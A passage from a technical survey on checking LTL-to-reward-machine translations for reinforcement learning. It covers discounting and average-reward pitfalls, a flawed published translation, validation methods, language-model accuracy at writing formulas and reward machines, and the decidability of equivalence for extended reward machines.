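The formulas can become very long. For a counter-free DFA with n states and m labels, *Specifying Robustness* cites an upper bound of m · 2^(2^O(n ln n)) on the formula's length. For infinite traces, Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert (2022), in *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic*, translate counter-free deterministic automata into LTL formulas of at most triply exponential length. To their knowledge, this was the first bound with a fixed number of stacked exponentials. These are worst cases, and the formula for A's machine is short. But if a formula runs to pages of nested operators, an auditor would be better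 off with the machine's diagram.

### Objectives over infinite traces

The agent never finishes the patrol task G F c, "coffee infinitely often", because after any finite history it may still succeed or fail. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) concludes that reward machines cannot express objectives over infinite sequences. This is true if the machine must recognise success from a finite history. A weaker requirement is that the best policies for the reward are also the best for the objective.

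*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines a translation as optimality-preserving if every policy that is optimal for the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the objective. The translator may use the environment's states, actions and labels, but not its transition probabilities, which a learner does not know. The guarantee must hold for all possible values of these probabilities.

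For some objectives, no reward that depends only on the current state, action and next state can guarantee that an optimal policy meets the objective. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At home, the car can stay put or drive to the station, from which it always returns. If policies are judged by their long-run average reward per step, visiting the station once and then staying at home forever scores the same as never leaving, so the first policy can't be optimal unless the second is too. Knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help, since every move in the example is certain.

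Discounting does not help either. With a discounted reward of this kind, some optimal policy takes the same action every time the car is at home, so the car visits the station either never or infinitely often. A reward machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, solves the problem under average reward by giving 1 per step only in the one-visit state.

#### Why discounting distorts even simple goals

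Discounted reward machines already fail for F c, "coffee sooner or later". Suppose the agent can choose between two routes. On the first, it gets coffee at the first step with probability 0.99 and otherwise never. On the second, it gets coffee with probability 0.01 at each step until it succeeds, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. At γ = 0.9, a machine that gives 1 for the first coffee values the first route at 0.99 and the second at

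0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.092.

The agent takes the first route, although the second is better for F c. It would choose correctly only with γ above about 0.9999.

Alur and colleagues prove that no choice of rewards and γ avoids this problem in every environment. If one action certainly reaches the goal and another certainly never does, the first must have a higher return. A slight change in the probabilities can make the first action occasionally fail and the second eventually succeed after a very long wait. Discounting makes the late success almost worthless, so the returns barely change and the agent still prefers the first action, even though the second is now more likely to reach the goal. The proof doesn't use the machine's finite number of states, so it also covers arbitrary history-based rewards.

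A translation can therefore give the correct reward on every trace and still lead to the wrong policy. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by assuming a deterministic environment, where each policy either satisfies the formula or doesn't, and discounting only favours faster success.

#### A translation to average reward

Average reward works for F c if the machine gives 1 at every step after the first coffee. The long-run average is then 1 on runs that reach coffee and 0 on the others, so a policy's expected average is its probability of success. The machine that gives 1 only once has an average of 0 on every run.

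Alur and colleagues prove that for G F c (coffee occurs infinitely often), no average-reward machine that reads only labels works in every environment. Such a machine must give a higher average reward for constant coffee than for no coffee. But coffee can occur infinitely often and still be so rare that it hardly raises the average. The machine then gives a higher expected average reward to frequent coffee with a small risk of failure than to rare coffee that is certain.

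The translation in the 2024 paper lets the machine read the environment's states and actions as well. Suppose an agent can stay in a hallway or walk to a coffee room and back, and its task is to visit the coffee room infinitely often. The machine selects one action for each state so that following these actions completes the task. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows them and stops giving reward if the agent deviates. Rewarding the agent wherever it could still complete the task would not work, because an agent that never left the hallway would receive full reward.

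The construction must also work when the possible transitions are unknown. The machine records every transition seen so far, uses this record to determine suitable actions, and lets the agent receive reward again when a new transition appears. The best average reward then equals the best probability of satisfying the objective. A policy whose average reward is within ε of the best also satisfies the objective with a probability within ε of the best.

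The record makes the machine exponentially large. With two environment states, two actions and a two-state automaton, there are 16 conceivable transitions and up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 records. If the possible transitions are known in advance, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton for the objective. The paper gives an algorithm that eventually learns an optimal policy, but no algorithm can guarantee a good one within a number of samples fixed in advance.

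#### Translations that depend on a parameter

Other translations avoid the large machine but require a parameter that the user cannot choose reliably. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses a Büchi automaton and adds a goal state to the product of environment and automaton. The agent tries to reach this goal, and the run moves there with probability 1 − ζ after each accepting transition.

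A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the goal with probability 1, but a run with only k of them, which fails the objective, still reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ. For k = 20, this probability is 0.88 at ζ = 0.9 but 0.02 at ζ = 0.999. The translation is correct for every ζ above some threshold, but the threshold depends on the environment's unknown probabilities. If some policy satisfies the objective with certainty, the translation is in theory correct for any ζ strictly between 0 and 1.

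Even then, a low ζ can fail in practice. Hahn and colleagues tested a model with two chains of states. One had accepting transitions along the way but ended in failure, while the other had none until it reached a successful end. They trained an agent with Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. At low values of ζ, the agent rated the chains equally and chose between them at random, so it satisfied the objective with probability 0.5. At higher values, the probability jumped to 1.

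Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, note that raising ζ makes the reward come very late on average, so training needs long episodes. They propose a different reward scheme to reduce the delay. Alur and colleagues describe another approach with two discount factors, one for accepting states and one for the rest. It too works only when the discounting is weak enough, and how weak depends on the unknown probabilities. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) combines a Büchi objective with ordinary rewards, and the objective takes priority only if its weight is large enough.

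For such translations, checking the automaton cannot show that the parameter is suitable. If a model of the environment is available, it is safer to compute the trained policy's probability of satisfying the original formula. Hahn and colleagues did this in 2018 with a model checker that had full access to each test environment.

### A published translation that was wrong

Some published translations have contained errors in this step. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues published a translation based on deterministic Rabin automata. Such an automaton has one or more pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions. It accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in G infinitely often and those in B only finitely often. The translation creates a separate reward function for each pair, with a positive reward for G and a penalty for B. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy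 satisfies the objective with probability 1, then at least one pair has a reward function whose optimal policies all do so too, provided the penalty is large enough and the discounting weak enough.

Hahn and colleagues gave two counterexamples. The first is a two-by-two grid in which the agent starts in one corner and must settle in either of the two neighbouring corners without entering the opposite one. The agent can rest or move, and a move takes it to the horizontal neighbour with probability p and to the vertical neighbour otherwise. Moving once and then resting always succeeds. But each reward function favours only one of the two acceptable corners, so the agent keeps moving if it lands in the other and risks entering the forbidden one. At p = 0.5, the resulting policy succeeds with probability 2/3 under either function.

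The second counterexample has only one pair and no penalties. The reward depends on how often accepting transitions occur, while the objective requires only that they occur infinitely often. A policy that is certain to accept once every ten steps has an average reward of 0.1. A policy that accepts at every step in half of its runs, and never accepts in the other half, has an average reward of 0.5. The reward therefore favours the second policy, even though it fails the objective with probability 0.5.

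The automata in these examples were correct, so comparing them with the formulas would not have revealed the error. An automaton can also accept the right traces and still be unsuitable. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) requires automata to be good-for-MDPs, meaning that an agent can resolve any nondeterministic choices without seeing the future. For example, an automaton might have to guess at the first step whether the second label will contain c, and accept only if the guess is right. It accepts every trace, since a correct guess always exists. But if a coin flip decides the second label, the agent guesses correctly only half the time, so a formula that is always true appears to have a success probability of 0.5.

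### Four ways to check a translator

Translation validation checks each output against its input, as in the table for A. It does not require trust in the translator and covers every trace, but only for the formula being translated. The translator can make the check easier by supplying the matching between machine states and progressed formulas, so that the checker only has to confirm each row of the table. For LTL over infinite traces, the checker can apply the emptiness tests described earlier to the automaton and the formula.

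The checker can miss an error it shares with the translator. If both use a parser that wrongly treats X as weak next, or both apply the same wrong rule for assigning rewards, the checker will accept the wrong machine. It should therefore use separate code and explicitly defined semantics. It can also run out of time or memory, which leaves the translation unchecked.

Spot's ltlcross tool performs differential testing, which gives the same formulas to several translators and compares the results. For each formula φ, every translator produces one automaton for φ and one for ¬φ. No trace satisfies both formulas, so ltlcross checks that every automaton for φ has an empty intersection with every automaton for ¬φ. A faulty translator whose automata accept nothing would pass this test, so the tool also runs the automata on random graphs and checks that the translators agree about which graph states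 have accepted runs.

The approach finds errors without a trusted reference, but agreement between translators does not prove them correct. Translators based on the same published algorithm may share its mistakes, and random formulas may not resemble real tasks. If a fault affects one formula in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random formulas has about a 90% chance of missing it. Translators that follow different conventions for the operator X or the empty trace also produce false alarms.

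A round trip translates a formula into a machine and back, then checks whether the result is equivalent to the original. Quansah and Bonnah's test with stylised English was such a round trip. If the round trip starts from a machine instead, the last step is an ordinary comparison of two reward machines. But translating a machine into a formula may produce a huge formula, and machines that count may have no equivalent LTLf formula.

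Round trips can also miss two errors that cancel out. Suppose both translators treat F as covering only later steps, not the present one. The first turns A into a machine that ignores coffee at the first step and requires the office strictly after the coffee. The second translates that machine back into the original formula, F(c ∧ F o), but the agent trains on the wrong task. Checking the machine directly against the formula, with the correct meaning of F, would reveal the error.

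The most thorough option is a translator with a machine-checked correctness proof. Researchers have produced such translators from LTL to Büchi and Rabin automata in the proof assistant Isabelle. The proof covers every formula, including those that no tester would think of, but it covers the parser, the labelling function and the training code only if the theorem includes them. It also depends on the theorem's definition of the logic. If the theorem defines next as weak next and the specification's author meant strong next, the translation can be proved correct and still not match what the author intended.

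The step that attaches rewards to an automaton needs its own theorem, because a theorem that the automaton accepts the right traces does not cover those rewards. Sadigh and colleagues' translation, for example, would have failed even with a verified automaton. The reward theorem should be about the rewards on each trace for finite tasks and about optimal policies for infinite ones.

For LTLf and co-safe tasks of ordinary size, checking every output is the best default, because the check is fast and lets a developer keep using an efficient, unverified translator. The checker is also likely to be easier to verify in a proof assistant than the translator, because it only has to confirm a matching rather than find one. Differential testing is also useful during development. For objectives over infinite traces, the developer should choose a reward construction whose proof matches the training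 setup, including how it discounts or averages rewards, and then measure how often the trained policy satisfies the formula.

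## Checking formulas and reward machines written by language models

Translation validation works because the input and the output are both formal. When a language model translates an English sentence into a formula, a checker has no formal input to compare the formula with. Researchers therefore test models on sentences that already have a reference formula, and count how often the model's formula is equivalent to the reference.

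The usual test has four steps:

1. The model receives a sentence, often with a list of propositions, and writes a formula.
2. A parser checks that the formula is well-formed.
3. A program matches the formula's propositions with those in the reference, normally by name.
4. Spot or another checker decides whether the two formulas are language-equivalent.

Some studies compare the text of the formulas instead, which is too strict. If the reference is A = F(c ∧ F o) and the model writes the equivalent formula F(c ∧ o) ∨ F(c ∧ X F o), a text comparison marks it as wrong.

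### Matching propositions

Spot treats two propositions as the same only if their names are identical. If a language model writes F(coffee ∧ F office) and the reference formula A uses c for coffee, Spot reports a difference, so a correct answer counts as wrong.

Language models often get a formula's propositions wrong. Quansah and Bonnah gave general-purpose models requirements and definitions of their propositions, such as "lane departure detected" for p. The models failed mainly by using names that did not match the definitions or by inventing propositions. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o wrote well-formed formulas for 78.2% of the requirements but equivalent ones for only 14.7%.

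A more lenient matcher can make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong formula. If it accepts any formula that some pairing of the names makes equivalent to the reference, it will accept F(o ∧ F c), which has the errands in the wrong order, because swapping c and o turns it into A. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) renames propositions by order of first appearance to remove duplicates from a benchmark. This is sensible for that purpose, but a scoring program that did the same would accept the reversed errands. Someone has to pair the names according to what the propositions mean before comparing the formulas.

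Two vocabularies may not match one to one. In one of Parac and Ardon's environments, the reference has propositions for three colours and two shapes, while their language model produced one proposition for each of six objects. They had the same model define each of its propositions in terms of the reference's, so that "on the red triangle" becomes r ∧ t. A checker can assume such definitions, as it does facts about the environment, and then compare the specifications exactly.

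Definitions sometimes have to refer to earlier steps. Suppose c means that the agent is on the coffee square, as in the office gridworld of Toro Icarte and colleagues, and a model uses k to mean that the agent has collected coffee. Over infinite traces, the definition is

(k ↔ c) ∧ G(X k ↔ (k ∨ X c)).

Under this assumption, F(k ∧ o) is equivalent to A, because visiting the office while carrying coffee completes the errands. A program that replaced k with c would compare F(c ∧ o) with A and report a difference on any trace that starts with {c}, {o} and has no events after that.

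A wrong definition can hide an error or create one, so the exact check is only as reliable as the definitions. But a reviewer can read a short list of definitions much more easily than two nested formulas.

### How often the formulas are right

Models write well-formed formulas far more often than correct ones. The table combines results from Quansah and Bonnah with two other studies. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) tested models small enough to run locally, using 36 sentences that an earlier project had selected as hard. The tests differ too much to rank the systems by comparing rows.

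| System | Test | Well-formed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples (Ma and colleagues) | 112 aerospace requirements | 89.3% | 43.8% |
| Req2LTL with GPT-4o (Ma and colleagues) | 112 aerospace requirements | 100% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o, five examples (Quansah and Bonnah) | Requirements from 13 domains | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| NeuroNL2LTL (Quansah and Bonnah) | Requirements from 13 domains | 93.7% | 27.8% |
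| LTLGuard with Qwen2.5-14B (Andresel and colleagues) | 36 hard sentences | 97.2% | 50.0% |

Quansah and Bonnah used Spot to decide whether a formula was correct. Ma and colleagues used Spot only to check syntax, and counted a formula as correct if two experts independently agreed that it matched the reference.

GPT-4o found 98.5% of the propositions in the aerospace requirements but combined them correctly in only 49 of the 112 requirements. One requirement was that, in a certain mode, the output "will be set" to one of four navigation methods. The reference formula has an F before each method, which allows the system some time to set the output, whereas GPT-4o's formula requires the output to be set immediately.

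Req2LTL and NeuroNL2LTL both make the model's task easier by having it write an intermediate form instead of LTL. In Req2LTL, the model breaks the sentence step by step into a tree of conditions, and fixed rules turn the tree into LTL. Without the tree, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 65.2%. NeuroNL2LTL trains a model to write stylised English, which a parser converts into LTL. Without this step, accuracy fell from 27.8% to 16.7%.

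Bayat and colleagues tested newer models in 2026. They generated 897 different formulas at random with Spot and added 578 equivalent rewrites. Fixed rules turned each formula into stilted English, and three language models paraphrased the result, giving 5,900 sentences in all. The propositions are placeholders such as prop_1, so matching them by name is reliable. Spot compared every answer with the original formula.

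| Model | Correct, no examples | Correct, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

Newer models are already available and may do better. The models' ranking also depends on the test. On an older set of 42 formulas, GPT-5.5 without examples beat Claude Opus 4.7 without examples, but by only two formulas.

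Errors became more frequent as the formulas' meaning became more complex, while sentence length had a much smaller effect. Bayat and colleagues measured complexity by the size of the smallest Büchi automaton that Spot found for each formula. With the other measures held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in this size multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.44, compared with 0.91 for an increase of one standard deviation in sentence length.

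The task became harder when Bayat and colleagues replaced the placeholders with propositions about coloured regions that a robot can visit. Claude Opus 4.7 was then right on 48.4% of the instructions. Part of the drop may come from GPT-5.4-mini's rewording of the instructions to sound natural. The scoring also ignores the environment, so it marks a formula wrong even if it differs from the reference only when the robot is in two non-overlapping regions at once, which is impossible.

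### Checks that need no reference

There is no reference formula to compare against outside a benchmark, but a program can still reject some bad output. NeuroNL2LTL uses Spot to test whether each formula is satisfiable and whether some trace violates it. A formula that fails either test cannot be a useful requirement.

Checking that a formula is satisfiable and non-trivial misses most errors. Quansah and Bonnah report that 71.6% of the wrong formulas passed both tests, though the pass rate they give for all formulas, 86.2%, implies a higher figure of about 81%. In a sample of 100 errors that passed, the most common was an operator with the wrong scope (41%), such as (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Another 28% were mix-ups between similar operators, such as until and weak until.

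Making more formulas well-formed does not necessarily make more of them correct, either. On 70 common requirements, Andresel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B alone wrote well-formed formulas 95.7% of the time and correct ones 68.5% of the time. Adding a grammar to the prompt and blocking ungrammatical output raised the well-formed share to 97.1% but lowered the correct share to 50.0%. The correct share rose to 75.7% when the prompt also included similar sentences with their formulas. NeuroNL2LTL repairs faulty output automatically, but only 18.4% of the repaired formulas were correct, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair.

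Quansah and Bonnah also used the tests as a training reward. The model earned reward for output that parsed and for formulas that were satisfiable and non-trivial, and lost some if the output needed repair. Removing this training stage lowered accuracy from 27.8% to 18.2%. But a model that answered F p to every requirement would always receive the maximum reward. Where the training data include a reference formula, rewarding equivalence with it would prevent this.

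A solver can also check whether all the requirements in a set can hold together. Andresel and colleagues combined "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made". Their solver found the contradiction and returned the conflicting parts. When they changed the second sentence to "no request shall be granted", the language model mistranslated it as G ¬request. The solver again reported a contradiction, between G ¬request and F request, which pointed to the faulty translation. Without the third requirement, the other two formulas would have been consistent and the check would have missed the error.

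### When the reference is doubtful

An equivalence check assumes that the reference is right. One of the aerospace requirements describes a navigation system that uses two modules. The attitude angle must be a weighted average of their outputs unless the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. The experts' formula has the form

G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps))).

U requires its second argument to become true eventually, so this formula requires one of the two events to happen. A flight on which both modules keep working and GPS never returns violates the formula, although the sentence does not forbid it. Using weak until (W) instead of U would avoid the problem.

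GPT-4o wrote G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average), which Ma and colleagues present as an error. If dual mode always lasts until one of the two events, this formula is equivalent to the experts' formula with W in place of U. In that case, GPT-4o's formula is arguably better than the experts'.

An English sentence can also have several readings. Andresel and colleagues point out that in "every request is followed by a grant", the grant could come in the same step, in the next step or at any later step. In their tests, LTLGuard matched the expert's reading on 18 of the 36 hard sentences (50.0%). Counting any plausible reading as correct raised the score to 23 (63.9%). For both scores, the prompt left out stored examples that resembled the test sentences. With those examples included, the system matched the expert on 27. Changing the formula stored with such an example also changed the model's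 reading of the test sentence, so whoever writes the examples partly decides how the system resolves ambiguity.

The coffee task has the same problem. In one example from Bayat and colleagues' prompt, prop_1 eventually holds "and after that eventually prop_2 holds". Their formula has the form of A, but a reader who takes "after that" literally would write B, F(c ∧ X F o).

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, audited four widely used benchmarks and removed 18 pairs whose formulas were wrong, trivial or unsuitable for finite traces. In one benchmark, 76 of the 100 test items also appeared in the training data. In two others, they removed 60 pairs, about 31%, because strict and loose readings of words such as "first" gave different formulas. Small differences between scores on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of which system is better.

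### Grouping samples by equivalence

If there is no reference, or the sentence is ambiguous, a program can get several formulas from the model and group the equivalent ones. It needs to compare each new formula with only one member of each group, since equivalence is transitive.

Suppose five answers to "get coffee and go to the office" are A, the longer equivalent of A given above, B twice, and C = F c ∧ F o. The groups have sizes 2, 2 and 1. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, measure agreement as the share of pairs that fall into the same group. For n samples in groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, it is

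(n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …) / (n(n − 1)).

Here that gives (2 + 2 + 0)/20 = 0.2. Grouping by text would separate the two versions of A and give 0.1, understating the agreement.

The program can then ask the user about distinguishing traces, as PICK does. The trace {o}, {c} separates C from the others, and {c, o} separates A from B, so two questions are enough. If all samples fall into one group, the program has no questions to ask.

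Samples from one model can share a mistake, so their agreement does not establish that a formula is right. Andresel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B three versions of the requirement that every message is eventually delivered. For two versions, the model wrote G F delivered, which requires infinitely many deliveries even if nobody sends a message. Comparing only these two answers would give false confidence in the formula.

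Using several models or settings should make shared mistakes less likely. Saha and colleagues compared formulas from four generators. All the candidate formulas had the same meaning for 86.7% of short benchmark sentences, which averaged 9 words, but for only 25.0% of sections of Virginia's driving law, which averaged 273 words. A user formalising traffic law would therefore face questions about most sections, and the traces would involve many propositions.

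NeuroStar, a system by Saha and colleagues, is meant to settle the disagreements without a user. It translates each candidate into a DFA and uses difference automata to find traces that the candidate alone accepts or alone rejects. It then checks these traces against the original text and instructs the generators to add or remove behaviour accordingly. This repeats until the candidates converge or the system reaches a limit. On benchmarks without ambiguous items, NeuroStar improved on the previous best system by 8 to 18 percentage points.

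The driving laws had no reference formulas. NeuroStar's formulas met a necessary condition for correctness on 89 of 106 sections, which does not prove them correct. The automata ensure that the candidates disagree on each trace, but they cannot determine which candidate reflects the law, so an automated judgement of that can still be wrong.

### Machine-written reward machines

For reward machines, Parac and Ardon compared generated machines with ones written by experts. They had the language model Gemma-4-31B write ten machines for each of twelve tasks. All 120 matched when the model used the experts' propositions, and 114 of 120 matched when it first had to invent the propositions. The other six were malformed, for example because they allowed two different transitions on the same label. A SAT solver can detect that fault without a reference machine.

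These results depend on the prompt, which asked the model to write a separate machine for each independent part of the task. A program then combined the machines. When the model had to write one machine for the whole task, only 87 of 120 matched. The model failed every time on three robot tasks in which the agent may do things in more than one order.

Parac and Ardon counted two machines as equivalent if they had the same minimal accepting label sequences of up to 15 steps. This does not fully check output equivalence, because it ignores rewards other than the one for success, including the −1 penalty their prompt requests when a machine leaves its accepting state. By the bound on distinguishing traces, 15 steps are always enough for two machines with eight states each, but may not be enough for larger ones. The pair search has no such limit and would take little compute, since two ten-state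 machines over five propositions need at most 10 × 10 × 32 = 3,200 comparisons.

An exact check would also reveal a fault caused by the prompt, which requires the model to merge two consecutive transitions if they have the same guard. For "get coffee twice", the merged machine gives the reward after the first coffee, so it differs from the correct machine on the trace {c}. None of the twelve tasks requires the same event twice in a row, so the tests could not reveal this fault.

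In the same study, Parac and Ardon trained the agents with expert-written reward machines, so the agents' success rates do not test the generated ones. The rates do show how much the agents' success depends on the labels. In the robot environment, the vision-language model detected an open window in only 40.3% of the images that showed one. On the task of closing and locking a drawer and a window, agents trained with such labels succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 97% for agents with true labels. With a different learning algorithm, agents reached 92% with the imperfect labels.

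### Language-model judges and exact checks

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes both a reward machine and Python code for the labelling function. The paper compares how well several open models do this on 1,000 tasks, using another language model, Qwen3-30B, to judge whether the results are correct. Larger models scored higher.

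Such a score combines the generator's errors with the judge's. It can also favour output that resembles the judge's own, a possible concern here because one of the best generators, Qwen3-32B, belongs to the same family as the judge. The pair search would give an exact verdict on the machines themselves and a distinguishing trace, but it needs a reference machine for each task, and writing 1,000 by hand would be slow. A compromise is to write references for a sample of the tasks, check the generated machines against them exactly, and use the results to estimate how often the judge is wrong. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest that future systems could use formal verification to correct their own machines.

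The automaton check does not cover the Python code. Two identical machines specify different tasks if one labelling function outputs the key label when the agent picks up the key and the other outputs it when the agent only faces the key. As with arbitrary reward code, a checker can compare two labelling functions completely in a small finite environment, but elsewhere it can usually only test them on recorded steps. This gap matters because a language model can be better at writing machines than at writing labelling code, as Mistral-Small was.

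The best argument for using a judge is that two correct specifications may describe the same event in different terms. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani et al., 2026) translates requirements for robots into queries for the model checker UPPAAL. One query might test whether a robot's coordinates match its destination, while another tests whether its navigation action has finished. Comparing the formulas alone cannot establish that these two queries mean the same thing.

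Of 72 queries that Gemini 3.1 Pro generated, 69 compiled and 25 matched the reference text exactly. A language-model judge accepted 31 of the remaining 44, which raised the accuracy from 34.7% to 77.8%. Many of these differed from the reference only in ways that an exact check could settle, such as the order of terms in a conjunction. But the judge's instructions allowed small differences in time limits, so it could accept queries that were not equivalent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the queries and the judgments.

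The two methods have different strengths and can be combined. A language model can propose that "navigation finished" means the same as "at the destination". A model checker can test whether the two always coincide in the system model, and an equivalence check can then compare the specifications under that definition. Users then need to rely on the language model's answer only where no model of the system exists.

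### Rewriting an existing specification

An engineer might ask a language model to simplify a formula that people have already approved, remove redundant states from an approved reward machine or convert either one to another tool's syntax. The checks described earlier apply directly, with the approved version as the reference, because its propositions are fixed and its meaning is exact. If the check finds a difference, the program can return the distinguishing trace to the model and ask for another attempt. The engineer does not have to trust the model, because only an equivalent version passes.

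The program must store the approved version where the model cannot change it and compare every attempt with that version. Comparing each attempt only with the previous one is safe if every earlier check found equivalence. If one check timed out, or someone accepted a small difference, later checks would preserve any error introduced at that step.

Intended changes need a little more work. Suppose the engineer asks for A with a ban on decorations. The new formula should be different from A, so a plain equivalence check does not help. Two other checks do:

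- the new formula implies G ¬d;
- the new formula and A are equivalent under the assumption G ¬d.

If both checks succeed, the new formula is equivalent to A ∧ G ¬d. If the model returns F c ∧ F o ∧ G ¬d, which doesn't require the errands to be done in order, the first check succeeds and the second fails on the trace {o}, {c}.

The accuracy figures above are for translation from English, so they don't measure how often models change the meaning of a specification when they rewrite it. The nearest evidence comes from Bayat and colleagues' benchmark, where three models had to paraphrase English sentences without changing their exact logical meaning. Reviewers looked at the paraphrases for which none of the tested models had found an equivalent formula, and reworded 29.3% of all paraphrases. This raised the average score by 9.3 points without examples in the prompt and 10.7 points with them.

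Some of those paraphrases may have been unclear rather than wrong, and English is easier to distort than a formula, so the 29.3% figure does not estimate how often models change a formula's meaning when they rewrite it. A researcher could easily measure that rate by asking a model to simplify each of the 897 formulas and using Spot to count the results that are no longer equivalent to the originals.

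## Richer reward machines and the limits of decidability

The exact checks for reward machines work because each machine has finitely many states. Some tasks need more memory. If an agent must deliver one coffee for every order and the number of orders is unlimited, no finite set of states can keep count. Researchers have therefore extended reward machines with counters, stacks, stored numbers and conditions about groups of objects. They have mostly studied what the new machines can express and how agents learn from them, so most of the answers about equivalence come from automata theory.

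The table gives these answers for deterministic machines that output plain numbers.

| What the machine adds | Is output equivalence decidable? |
|---|---|
| One counter | Yes, in polynomial time |
| A stack | Yes, but possibly at enormous cost |
| Two or more counters | No |
| Variables with finitely many values | Yes |
| Stored numbers that it only tests for equality | Yes |
| Stored numbers that it can also increase, decrease and test for zero | No |
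| Linear inequalities over the environment state | Yes |
| First-order conditions over a fixed, finite set of objects | Yes |

### Counters and stacks

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds non-negative integer counters to reward machines. Each transition depends on the current state, the label and which counters are zero, and it can add a fixed amount to each counter or subtract one. In the paper's example, the agent must see the letter A any number of times, then B, then C as many times as it saw A. One counter goes up with each A and down with each C, and the automaton gives a reward of 1 when the counter returns to zero.

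With one counter, equivalence is decidable. *Weighted One-Deterministic-Counter Automata* (2023) places the problem in the same complexity class as equivalence of DFAs, which implies a polynomial-time algorithm. Two inequivalent one-counter automata always differ on some trace of polynomial length, and the counters stay small on such a trace, so an algorithm only has to search pairs of states and small counter values. The result concerns automata that accept or reject, but it carries over to rewards if the automaton reads pairs of a label and a reward, as in the encoding by Xu and colleagues.

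The one-sided check, whether one machine ever gives more reward than another, is undecidable even for machines with one counter. Suppose a trace records the commands of a program with two counters, x and y, including the claimed result of each test for zero. Machine 1 gives a reward of 1 at the end if the commands follow the program until it halts and all claims about x are correct. Machine 2 gives a reward of 1 at the end if any claim about y is wrong. Each machine needs only one counter because it checks claims about only one of the program's counters. Machine 1 gives more than machine 2 exactly when the trace is a correct record of a run that halts, so deciding whether such a trace exists would solve the halting problem.

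*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to reward machines. A stack is a list in which the machine can read and change only the top item. In one task, the agent must find a treasure in a maze and leave by the same route. The machine adds each move to the stack as the agent enters. On the way out, it compares each move with the top symbol and removes that symbol if the move reverses it. Deterministic machines with a stack can express more than machines with one counter, but less than machines with two.

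Géraud Sénizergues proved that equivalence is decidable for deterministic stack machines, though it is undecidable for nondeterministic ones. Later work bounded the running time in the deterministic case by a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the size of the machines. The known lower bounds are far smaller, so a much faster algorithm may exist. *Weighted One-Deterministic-Counter Automata* also mentions an easier class, in which every move reads a label and the two stacks always have the same height. Equivalence for this class has an exponential-time algorithm. Two versions of the maze machine that add and remove symbols at the same steps would belong to this class.

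Two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine, as Bester and colleagues note, so equivalence is undecidable for the same reason as for arbitrary reward code.

### Numbers and objects

Equivalence remains decidable if the machines' variables have finitely many values. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) uses a variable for the number of boxes the agent still has to collect. Its numeric reward machine is small however many boxes there are, and a program unfolds it into an ordinary reward machine before training. The unfolded machine has a state for each subset of collected boxes, so ten boxes give at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and thirty give more than a billion. A checker can compare two unfolded machines exactly, as long as they fit in memory. Levina and colleagues exclude continuous variables because unfolding them would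 produce infinitely many states.

Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, let the machine store numbers read from events. For example, after the agent moves north by some distance, it must move south by the same distance. If distances have no upper limit, the machine has infinitely many states.

Whether equivalence is decidable then depends on what the machine can do with the stored numbers. If it only tests them for equality, a checker can ignore their values and track which ones are equal. When two machines store one number each, the numbers are either equal or different, so each pair of machine states has only two cases. But a stored number that the machine can increase, decrease and test for zero is a counter, and two counters make equivalence undecidable.

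*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the labelling function and uses guards that are linear conditions on the environment state, such as x ≥ 3 ∧ y < 2. The machine still has finitely many states even when the environment has infinitely many, so the pair search works as before, with a solver for linear arithmetic in place of the SAT solver. Because the guards replace the labelling function, the check covers errors that a comparison of ordinary reward machines would miss.

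Krug and Neider require a logic in which satisfiability and validity are decidable, which also lets a checker test whether a machine's guards overlap or leave gaps. Their definition of determinism allows two guards to overlap if both transitions lead to the same state, even if the rewards differ, so a checker should also test for conflicting rewards. Krug and Neider note that Zhou and Li had earlier used the name "symbolic reward machine" for a different model, whose guards and rewards can be functions of the whole history. Without restrictions on those functions, equivalence is undecidable, as it is for arbitrary code.

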